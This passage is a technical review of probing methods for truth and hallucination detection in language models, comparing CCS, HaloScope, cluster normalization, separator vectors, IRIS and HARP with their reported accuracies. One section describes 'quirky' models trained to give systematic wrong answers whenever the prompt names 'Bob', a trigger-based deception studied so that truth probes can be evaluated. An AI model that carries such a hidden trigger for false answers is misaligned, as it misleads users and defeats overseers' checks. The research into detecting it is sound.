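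*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the extra word matters because models also represent combinations of features. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so subtraction should cancel the word itself, but it can leave the combinations. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Subtracting the "negative" text's number from the "positive" text's then gives 2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair. These values average zero over the dataset, so normalization doesn't remove them.

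Laurito and colleagues also show why CCS is drawn to features with high variance. Let X and Y be the projections of a pair's two normalized embeddings onto some direction. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E denotes an average over pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from the center, which lets the probe be confident. The last term adds to the variance when they lie on opposite sides, which makes the probe consistent. A direction with a large variance of differences therefore also tends to have a low CCS loss. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, CCS and the leading direction agreed on more questions than their separate accuracies would predict.

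The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews whom everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The label-free methods mostly predicted this opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This happened after one mention of the opinion with Chinchilla and T5-11B, and after about five with T5-FLAN-XXL.

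Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the models represented Alice's beliefs. The methods could instead have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. In the "positive" text, the two words match if and only if Alice likes the film, so both explanations predict the same result.

In the third experiment, the prompt described Alice, an anti-capitalist who sorts texts by topic but always gives the wrong answer for texts about companies. It included examples of her sorting but no opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for companies but did well on other topics. The leading direction and k-means stayed accurate.

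The size of these effects varied by model and dataset. For Chinchilla on DBpedia, the leading direction still represented the correct choice, because the correct choice varied more than the random word. For T5-11B on the same dataset, every label-free method scored near chance in the random-word test, although logistic regression with labels solved the task.

### Removing distractions before the search

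Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalization as a remedy. It changes the step before CCS or the leading direction:

1. Average the two embeddings of each contrast pair. The average keeps what the texts share, such as "Banana", while the difference between true and false largely cancels.
2. Group similar averages into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the embeddings of the two kinds of text ("positive" and "negative") separately.

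In the "Banana" example, a good clustering puts the two words into separate clusters. The unwanted difference is 2 for every pair in one cluster and −2 for every pair in the other, so subtracting each cluster's average removes it.

They repeated the first two experiments on IMDb with Mistral-7B and got these accuracies:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization (%) | Cluster normalization (%) | Logistic regression with labels (%) |
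|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Leading direction of differences | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Stated opinion | Leading direction of differences | 68 | 69 | 85 |

With logistic regression as the ceiling, cluster normalization recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. The exception was the leading direction with a stated opinion, which hardly changed.

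The replication also found weaker distraction effects than the original. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes tracked Alice's stated opinion, even though most scored near chance on sentiment. Laurito and colleagues tried the anti-capitalist experiment on three models and couldn't reproduce the effect.

HaloScope can't use this remedy as it stands. Clustering pair averages is safe because the averages contain little information about which text is true. HaloScope has only single answers, so a cluster might contain mostly true answers or mostly false ones. Centering each cluster would then remove the difference between true and false answers that HaloScope needs.

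### The same question in a different prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts without a planted distraction. They showed Chinchilla a TruthfulQA question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. In some versions, they first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, either directly or as instructions given to a "Professor Smith". These additions made the label-free methods more accurate, especially the leading direction and k-means.

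Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims. The extra text raised the accuracy of the leading direction from 66% to 79%, and that of CCS from 66% to 73% or 76%. Logistic regression scored 81% with each of the three prompts. The embeddings therefore contained about the same amount of usable information with each prompt, but the prompt affected how easily a label-free method could find it. Cluster normalization made almost no difference.

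### Models trained to give wrong answers

The distraction experiments change the text a model reads. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) instead trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

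A useful truth direction should keep tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, even though the model's output there is often wrong. To test this, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by how much of a performance gap it closed:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained with Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. On hard questions, the ceiling averaged 87% and the floor averaged 53%. The last column below shows the average results converted back into approximate AUROCs.

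| Method | Training questions | Share of gap closed (%) | Approximate AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | Alice, easy | 75 | 79 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54 | 71 |
| Leading direction of differences | Alice, easy | 54 | 71 |
| CCS | All | 15 | 58 |
| Leading direction of differences | All | 36 | 65 |

The first three rows are encouraging because the probes found a direction that often stayed related to the truth when the model's output did not. CCS and the leading direction rarely switched to Bob's answers, and if they worked on Alice's questions, they usually worked on Bob's too. Supervised probes from later layers, however, sometimes followed the model's output.

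The last two rows undermine the main reason for avoiding labels. CCS and the leading direction can be fitted to any question, including those nobody can check, but fitting them to all the examples made both much worse. They worked best when fitted to easy questions in prompts where the model was known to answer correctly. Someone who can identify such questions can probably label them too. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

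They also varied the format of the prompts for Mistral-7B, again training on Alice's easy questions. With one template per dataset, CCS closed 67% of the gap and the leading direction 59%. When they mixed ten or more templates in different styles, these figures fell to −1% and 6%. Logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every mixed prompt ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered to 52% and the leading direction to 64%.

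This result is particularly relevant to HaloScope because ordinary variation in wording misled the label-free methods, even though they used contrast pairs. It did not mislead the supervised probe.

### Statements chosen so that little else varies

The best evidence that a leading direction can represent truth comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", with one topic and one template per set. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the first two principal components of the embeddings visibly separated true statements from false ones. They found these components without labels or contrast pairs, and used labels only to color the plotted points.

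The first component from the statements about cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including more varied claims that other researchers had collected, so the direction isn't specific to cities.

Marks and Tegmark designed the statements to have little variation apart from truth, and they describe what happened when other variation remained:

- They normally took the hidden state of the period at the end of each statement. When they used the last word instead, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, for instance putting those that ended in "China" together whether or not they were true.
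- In comparisons of numbers, the size of the numbers dominated the top components. They restricted the statements to numbers between 51 and 99 to avoid this.
- Even then, the smaller LLaMA-2-7B grouped the comparisons by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty".
- For LLaMA-2-13B, statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions, so a direction that was right for one set was backwards for the other. For LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions agreed.

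HaloScope uses the last token of the answer, which in short trivia answers is often part of a name. The exception for "China" suggests that the leading direction could partly sort such answers by how they end.

### Why negation can reverse a truth direction

Supervised probes have shown a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth.

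Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. One, g, separates true from false in all statements. The other, q, does so in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. If t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, then the part of the embedding that depends on truth is

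t·g + t·s·q

Affirmative statements therefore separate along g + q and negated ones along g − q. If g and q are perpendicular, the dot product of these two directions is

(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

When q is longer than g, the result is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. When the lengths are equal, the two directions are at right angles. When g is longer, the probe also works on negated statements.

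Poulis and colleagues observed all three stages in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers g explained more than q. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0% on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark saw the same rotation across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

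With labeled examples of both kinds, a method can find g and ignore q. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, a detector built this way recognized 95% of lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. A label-free method cannot control for q in this way. TruthfulQA adds a further risk because truthful answers often deny a misconception, so a direction that only tracked negation could score well there and fail on other questions.

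### From single statements to free-form answers

Truth directions also change with the task. Poulis and colleagues compared simple facts about cities with arithmetic and with counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts and in later layers for arithmetic and counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of 57% on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 82%, so the model still encoded truth for the longer lists but along a different direction.

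Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier.

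Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that linear classifiers of answer correctness had little in common across tasks and didn't transfer. They suggest this is because the hidden states form clearly separate clusters for each task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No two directions from the same model had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17. Random directions in thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02, so the largest values indicate some overlap, but not a single shared direction.

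Poulis and colleagues report that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised probes trained on one task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Pooling different tasks could instead hurt HaloScope, because if the answers form one cluster per task, the leading direction will probably run between clusters.

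HaloScope's own tests mostly avoid this problem by using one dataset at a time. But neither those tests nor the studies above examine what HaloScope's top directions encode. The directions could track truth, or instead topic, length, format or the last word of the answer.

### Truth, belief, confidence and common opinion

Even a direction that separates true from false statements may not represent truth itself. It may instead represent how likely a sentence is, or what the model or a speaker it is imitating believes. For example, "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false, but people often repeat it, so a language model may assign it a high probability. The model may still represent the sentence internally as false, which is roughly what researchers mean when they say that a model believes it to be false. It might also write the sentence because it is imitating somebody who believes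 it.

Marks and Tegmark took care to separate truth from probability. For affirmative statements about cities, a statement's truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflict, so the truth probes detected more than probability.

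Marks and Tegmark shifted the hidden states of false statements along various directions and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B moved towards calling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is for a real true statement. The direction from the average state of false statements about cities to that of true ones, with negated statements included, scored 0.85, while the CCS direction scored 0.31. The direction from unlikely to likely text classified truth poorly but scored 0.70, and they couldn't explain why it worked so well.

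Models may connect truth with confidence because doing so improves their predictions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer toy model trained on sequences that contain two facts, either both correct or both random. If the first is wrong, the second is unpredictable, so the model makes better predictions by lowering its confidence. The toy model develops a truth direction that represents whether the preceding text is reliable, and it uses this direction to adjust its confidence.

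Separating truth from common opinion is harder. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they can't tell a direction for "true" from one for "widely believed". Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with better methods, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

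The distinction between truth and belief matters most when a model judges its own answers. In many probing studies, the researchers supply the false statements, and a model that has learned the facts can recognize them as false. But a model often treats its own wrong answers as correct, and a perfect belief detector would then accept them. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions and reached an AUROC of 91% on Llama-3.1-8B. OpenHalDet's supervised probe reached only 77% on answers the same model wrote itself. The studies differ in other ways, including the choice of layer, so belief may explain only part of the gap.

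A direction that tracks a model's confidence can detect some errors that a direction tracking its beliefs misses, because a model is often unsure when it guesses. It works less well for misconceptions that the model repeats confidently. HaloScope's large lead over perplexity and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA in 2024 suggests that it detected more than the uncertainty those two methods measure, but the extra signal could have come from truth, negation or wording.

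## What other ways of labeling unlabeled answers have been tried?

HaloScope's classifier can learn from any automatic labels, not only those from its subspace. Researchers have also tried labels based on reference texts, the model's stated confidence, and agreement between sampled answers. These labels are all imperfect proxies for truth, and a classifier can learn their errors too. The clearest improvements on HaloScope come from methods that also use some true labels.

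### One classifier, four sources of labels

Du and colleagues kept HaloScope's classifier and changed only the score used to label its training answers. They used the same validation set to choose the threshold and other settings for each score. The table shows the resulting AUROCs for LLaMA-2-7b-chat.

| Source of pseudo-labels | What stands in for truth | TruthfulQA (%) | TyDiQA-GP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
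| SelfCheckGPT | Support from other sampled answers | 57.38 | 52.47 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning between sampled answers | 65.98 | 77.06 |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Opposite values for opposite answers | 69.13 | 82.83 |
| HaloScope's subspace | Closeness to the average answer | 78.64 | 94.04 |

The subspace labels beat the next best source by 9.5 and 11.2 points. The other three sources rank in the same order as when their scores are used to detect hallucinations without a classifier. Training a classifier improved on those scores by only 1 to 4 points, so its performance here depended mostly on its labels.

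Training a classifier on semantic entropy labels is still useful in practice, because the classifier needs only the hidden state of the original answer, while semantic entropy needs ten extra answers for every new question.

The ranking might change on newer models such as Qwen3-8B, where semantic entropy beat HaloScope on TruthfulQA and might also provide better training labels.

### Adding a few true labels

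Park and colleagues combine unlabeled answers with a small labeled set. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector is a list of numbers (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B) that they add to the hidden state of every token at one layer. They add it after the model has finished its answer, so it changes only the detector's input. It worked best when added at a layer between roughly 4 and 10.

All answers get the same vector, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the vector can shift the answers' embeddings differently and separate them. If those layers were linear, every embedding would shift by the same amount and the distances between answers would stay the same.

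The detector takes the last token's embedding at the final layer and scales it to length one. It compares this embedding, r, with two prototypes, μ_H for hallucinated answers and μ_T for truthful ones:

p_H = exp(κ μ_H · r) / [exp(κ μ_H · r) + exp(κ μ_T · r)]

Here p_H is the estimated probability of a hallucination, and κ controls how sharply it depends on the two similarities. Training has three stages:

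1. Adjust the vector so that labeled answers gather around the correct prototype. Park and colleagues use 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each other dataset.
2. Use the resulting detector to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabeled answers.
3. Add the 128 most confident cases to the labeled set and train again.

#### Keeping the two classes in proportion

The second stage uses optimal transport, a method for matching one set of quantities to another at the lowest total cost. Here it divides the unlabeled answers between the two classes so that the class sizes match the proportions in the labeled set. If q_H and q_T are an answer's pseudo-label probabilities and p_T = 1 − p_H, the solution has the form

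q_H / q_T = b · (p_H / p_T)²⁰

The constant b is the same for all answers, so this step keeps their order and moves only the cut-off. Suppose five answers have hallucination probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A cut-off of 0.5 would label all five truthful. If 40% of the labeled answers are hallucinated, optimal transport labels the first two as hallucinated.

The third stage may undo this balance, because Park and colleagues measure confidence by how well the pseudo-label agrees with the detector's original probability. In the example, they would keep the final answer first and the two newly labeled hallucinations last.

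The class proportions are also uncertain. If 30% of all answers are hallucinated, the share in a random sample of 32 could easily be anywhere from 14% to 46%.

#### What the labels contribute

The next table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Small labeled set only (%) | With pseudo-labels added (%) | True labels for all training answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 80.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
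| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| SciQ | 82.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| NQ Open | 71.2 | 76.1 | 78.0 |

Most of the gain came from the small labeled set. Adding pseudo-labels then closed between half and three quarters of the remaining gap to full supervision. On TruthfulQA, the method reached 84.2%, higher than the 78.2% of a standard supervised probe trained with true labels for every answer.

The few labels solve three problems with HaloScope. They fix the orientation, because each prototype belongs to a known class. They give an estimate of the hallucination rate. They also help choose the feature, because the vector has to separate answers known to be true from those known to be false, whereas HaloScope's leading direction follows whatever varies most.

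The choice of feature seems to matter most. Without the vector, the prototypes scored only 52.2% on TruthfulQA despite having the same labels, and adding pseudo-labels left them at 52.0%. Park and colleagues got 83.6% when they replaced the vector with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Training therefore has to change the embeddings in some way, but it doesn't have to use the vector.

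Park and colleagues' pseudo-labels were most accurate when they selected few answers to label. Of the 128 pseudo-labels they normally used, 95.3% were correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% on TriviaQA. Accuracy eventually fell to 81.8% and 87.0% as they selected more answers.

Besides the 32 labeled answers, Park and colleagues used another 100 for validation, as HaloScope does, for a total of 132 on TruthfulQA.

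The detector transferred fairly well. After training on TruthfulQA, it scored 79.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0% when trained on TriviaQA itself. This is a harder test than HaloScope's transfer test, which transferred only the subspace.

A later paper, *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, also found that the separator vector beat HaloScope, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, the separator vector scored 89.7% and HaloScope scored 55.7%.

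### Answers that survive a small disturbance

The main proposal of that paper uses stability instead of true labels. Zhang and colleagues expect a model to hold on to a correct answer when its internal state changes slightly, and to switch more easily when it has hallucinated. Their method, answer-agreement representation shaping, works on models that write a reasoning trace before answering:

1. Take the hidden state of the trace's last token at the second-to-last layer and add random noise.
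2. Let the model write a new answer from there. Repeat this to get six new answers.
3. Ask the same model whether each new answer means the same as the original.
4. Train a linear map that moves the original answer's embedding closer to those of matching answers and further from those of different ones.

For one original answer, the training loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

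where s⁺ is the cosine similarity to a matching answer, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different answer, and τ is a setting called the temperature. With τ = 0.5, s⁺ = 0.9 and a single different answer at s⁻ = 0.5, the loss is 0.37. Moving the different answer to s⁻ = −0.5 lowers it to 0.06.

Existing detectors then use the new embeddings, and checking an answer requires no extra samples. HaloScope still produces its pseudo-labels by projection, but the map can shrink differences in style unrelated to the answer. The agreement labels apply to pairs of answers, so they don't show which side of a direction corresponds to truthful answers.

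| Dataset | HaloScope on Qwen3-8B: before → after (%) | HaloScope on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.78 → 71.03 | 58.10 → 66.59 |
| TriviaQA | 55.73 → 67.89 | 56.61 → 64.13 |
| GSM8K | 66.24 → 77.49 | 55.16 → 58.62 |
| MATH-500 | 59.81 → 66.79 | 63.77 → 73.34 |

HaloScope improved in all eight cases. The paper reports a larger gain for CCS, from 66.85% to 86.64% on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, but the version of CCS it used may have received true labels through the training pairs.

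How much the map improves HaloScope depends on careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues varied one setting at a time on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, and HaloScope's best result in each comparison was 71.0%. Other temperatures gave 54% to 65%. Training for 500 passes through the data instead of 300 gave 47%, below the 57.8% HaloScope reached without the map.

On the second split of the TruthfulQA data, the map raised the AUROC of HaloScope's score from 34.2% to 68.1%. The original score was probably reversed on that split, and flipping it would have done nearly as well, so the map may have added little beyond correcting the orientation.

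The kind of disturbance also matters. Deleting or masking parts of the trace helped HaloScope less than adding noise did, and all the detectors performed at chance when the trace was "paraphrased". But the paraphrasing prompt told the model to insert two or three plausible errors or irrelevant details, so this result doesn't show how ordinary rewording would work.

#### When a model is stably wrong

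A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it no matter how often its hidden state is disturbed, and this stability makes the false answer look truthful. Semantic entropy has the same weakness when all the sampled answers contain the same mistake.

The paper's theory includes this problem as a separate term. Let α be the probability that an answer survives the noise, and let e_α be the lowest error rate that any cut-off on α can achieve. Zhang and colleagues show that some supervised probe on the new embeddings has an error rate of at most

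C(1 − η) + e_α

where η is the probability that a matching answer ends up at least as close to the original as a different one does, and C is a constant. This informal version leaves out how well the probe can approximate the stability score. Better training can raise η, but it can't reduce e_α.

Suppose a model gives 70 true answers, of which 65 are stable, and 30 false ones, of which 10 are stable. Labeling stable answers true and unstable ones false mislabels 5 true answers and 10 false ones, or 15 of the 100. If no cut-off does better, e_α is 15%, and the guaranteed error rate can't be lower than that, however well the map works. A probe trained on ground-truth labels might still do better by using other information in the embeddings.

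To check that e_α is small in practice, Zhang and colleagues used stability alone to classify Qwen3-8B's answers to the GSM8K math problems, with 80.7% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without the model's own success rate, because if the model solves more than 80.7% of the problems, labeling every answer truthful would be more accurate. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, would also be a harder test of whether e_α is small.

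### The model's stated confidence

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether a statement is true and train on its reply. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) presents a version called IRIS, which checks single statements that may come from a person or another language model.

IRIS first has the model reason about whether the statement is true, then saves the hidden state of the last token of the reasoning, not of the statement. It uses another prompt to get the model's probability that the statement is correct. This probability serves as a soft label, a value between 0 and 1 instead of a firm "true" or "false". Higher values should mean "true", so the label has a built-in orientation.

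A small neural network learns to predict the soft labels from the hidden states. To limit the effect of bad labels, training mixes each one with the network's current prediction:

target = β · (stated confidence) + (1 − β) · (current prediction)

With β = 0.8, a stated confidence of 0.9 and a current prediction of 0.4 give a target of 0.8.

Srey and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections: True-False (mostly simple facts), HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's responses to difficult questions) and HELM (continuations of Wikipedia articles by six models). The table gives accuracy, not AUROC. The last column shows results for the same network as IRIS, trained on the same hidden states but with true labels.

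| Dataset | CCS (%) | Asking for step-by-step reasoning (%) | IRIS (%) | True labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 63.2 | 87.5 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| HaluEval2 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| HELM | 56.8 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.8 |

IRIS came within a point of full supervision on simple facts but trailed by 6 and 9 points on the other two collections. We would expect this if the labels reflect the model's confidence, because confident answers are more often correct for simple facts. A false statement gets a label close to "true" when the model has high confidence in it.

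Accuracy can mislead when most statements have the same label. On HaluEval2's open-domain statements, IRIS and two networks trained on true labels all scored exactly 93.22%, which is 55 correct out of 59. If 55 of the 59 statements had the same true label, all three would get this score by giving every statement that label.

Srey and colleagues also replaced the stated confidence with SAR, an uncertainty score computed from ten sampled responses, while keeping the same classifier. The better source of labels depended on the dataset. With SAR, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 73.9% on True-False and from 68.4% to 66.1% on HELM, but rose from 70.6% to 74.4% on HaluEval2.

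Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Srey and colleagues added "I think the answer is false" to the confidence prompt, the model gave every statement a confidence of zero, which made the labels useless. Poor prompts caused a similar problem on math datasets. The hidden states were more robust, and IRIS still reached 88.9% on True-False when the researchers added the same sentence only to the reasoning prompt.

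### Reference texts instead of human labels

Some methods avoid human labeling but still compare the model's output with a trusted text. As Srey and colleagues describe it, MIND, a method from 2024, cuts off a Wikipedia article, has a language model write the next sentence, and checks whether the named entities in the new sentence match those in the original. If they don't, MIND labels the new sentence a hallucination.

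MIND treats the next sentence of a Wikipedia article as the correct answer, although many other true sentences could follow. If the model writes that Marie Curie was the first woman to win the Davy Medal but the original sentence mentions a different name, MIND labels the statement false. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to predict departures from Wikipedia's text instead of factual errors.

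When Srey and colleagues tested MIND, it reached about 70% accuracy on held-out examples with its own labels, but only 51% to 54% on average on the three collections above. Their setup may have put MIND at a disadvantage, because it normally uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, and they used those of a different model.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) also avoid human labeling in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They collected LLaMA-2-7B's answers to questions about supplied passages, had a second model judge whether each passage supported the answer, and compared the answers with reference answers. The trained detector needs neither the judge nor the reference answers, but someone has to provide passages for the training questions. The labels use support from the passage as a proxy for truth, so the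 method can't label a chatbot's answers when no suitable text is available.

#### A subspace from the model's weights

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also uses singular value decomposition to find a subspace, as HaloScope does. But it decomposes the unembedding matrix W, the weights that turn the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token, so finding the subspace requires no answers.

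If h is a hidden state and aᵢ is its projection on the right singular vector vᵢ, then

W h = Σᵢ σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ

where σᵢ is the singular value and uᵢ the matching left singular vector. A direction with a very small σᵢ barely affects the choice of the next token. HARP keeps roughly the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, whereas HaloScope keeps the directions along which answers vary most.

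Hu and colleagues call this the "reasoning subspace" and assume it contains information about correctness that the model doesn't express in words. They found that removing it hardly changed which tokens ranked highest. This shows that the subspace has little effect on the next token, but not that it contains reasoning.

The HARP detector itself is supervised. Hu and colleagues generate ten answers per question, label them by comparing them with reference answers, and train a neural network on those labels. HARP therefore doesn't need pseudo-labels, and its results aren't evidence of how well a subspace works without supervision.

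The results suggest these directions are useful once labels are available. On TruthfulQA with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, HARP had an AUROC of 88.1%. The same kind of detector scored 68.6% with randomly chosen singular directions and 70.7% with an equal number of unprojected hidden-state values. Hu and colleagues didn't include a probe on the complete hidden state in these comparisons, so we can't tell whether the projection works better than using the whole state.

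*HARP* (ICLR 2026) reports a headline AUROC of 92.8% on TriviaQA, 7.5 points above HaloScope. Part of this lead may come from HARP's use of true labels, since HaloScope trained its classifier on pseudo-labels.

Hu and colleagues also use an unusual test set. They call a question "known" if at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct, then train on 75% of the known questions and test on the rest plus all the unknown ones. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognizing questions the model can't answer, without being good at separating right from wrong answers to questions the model sometimes gets right.

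For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues list 18 scores for competing methods on the three datasets that both papers use. All 18 are identical to the scores of Park and colleagues, who used a different test split and labeling rule. Hu and colleagues probably copied these scores, in which case HARP was not evaluated on the same split or with the same labeling rule as the competing methods.
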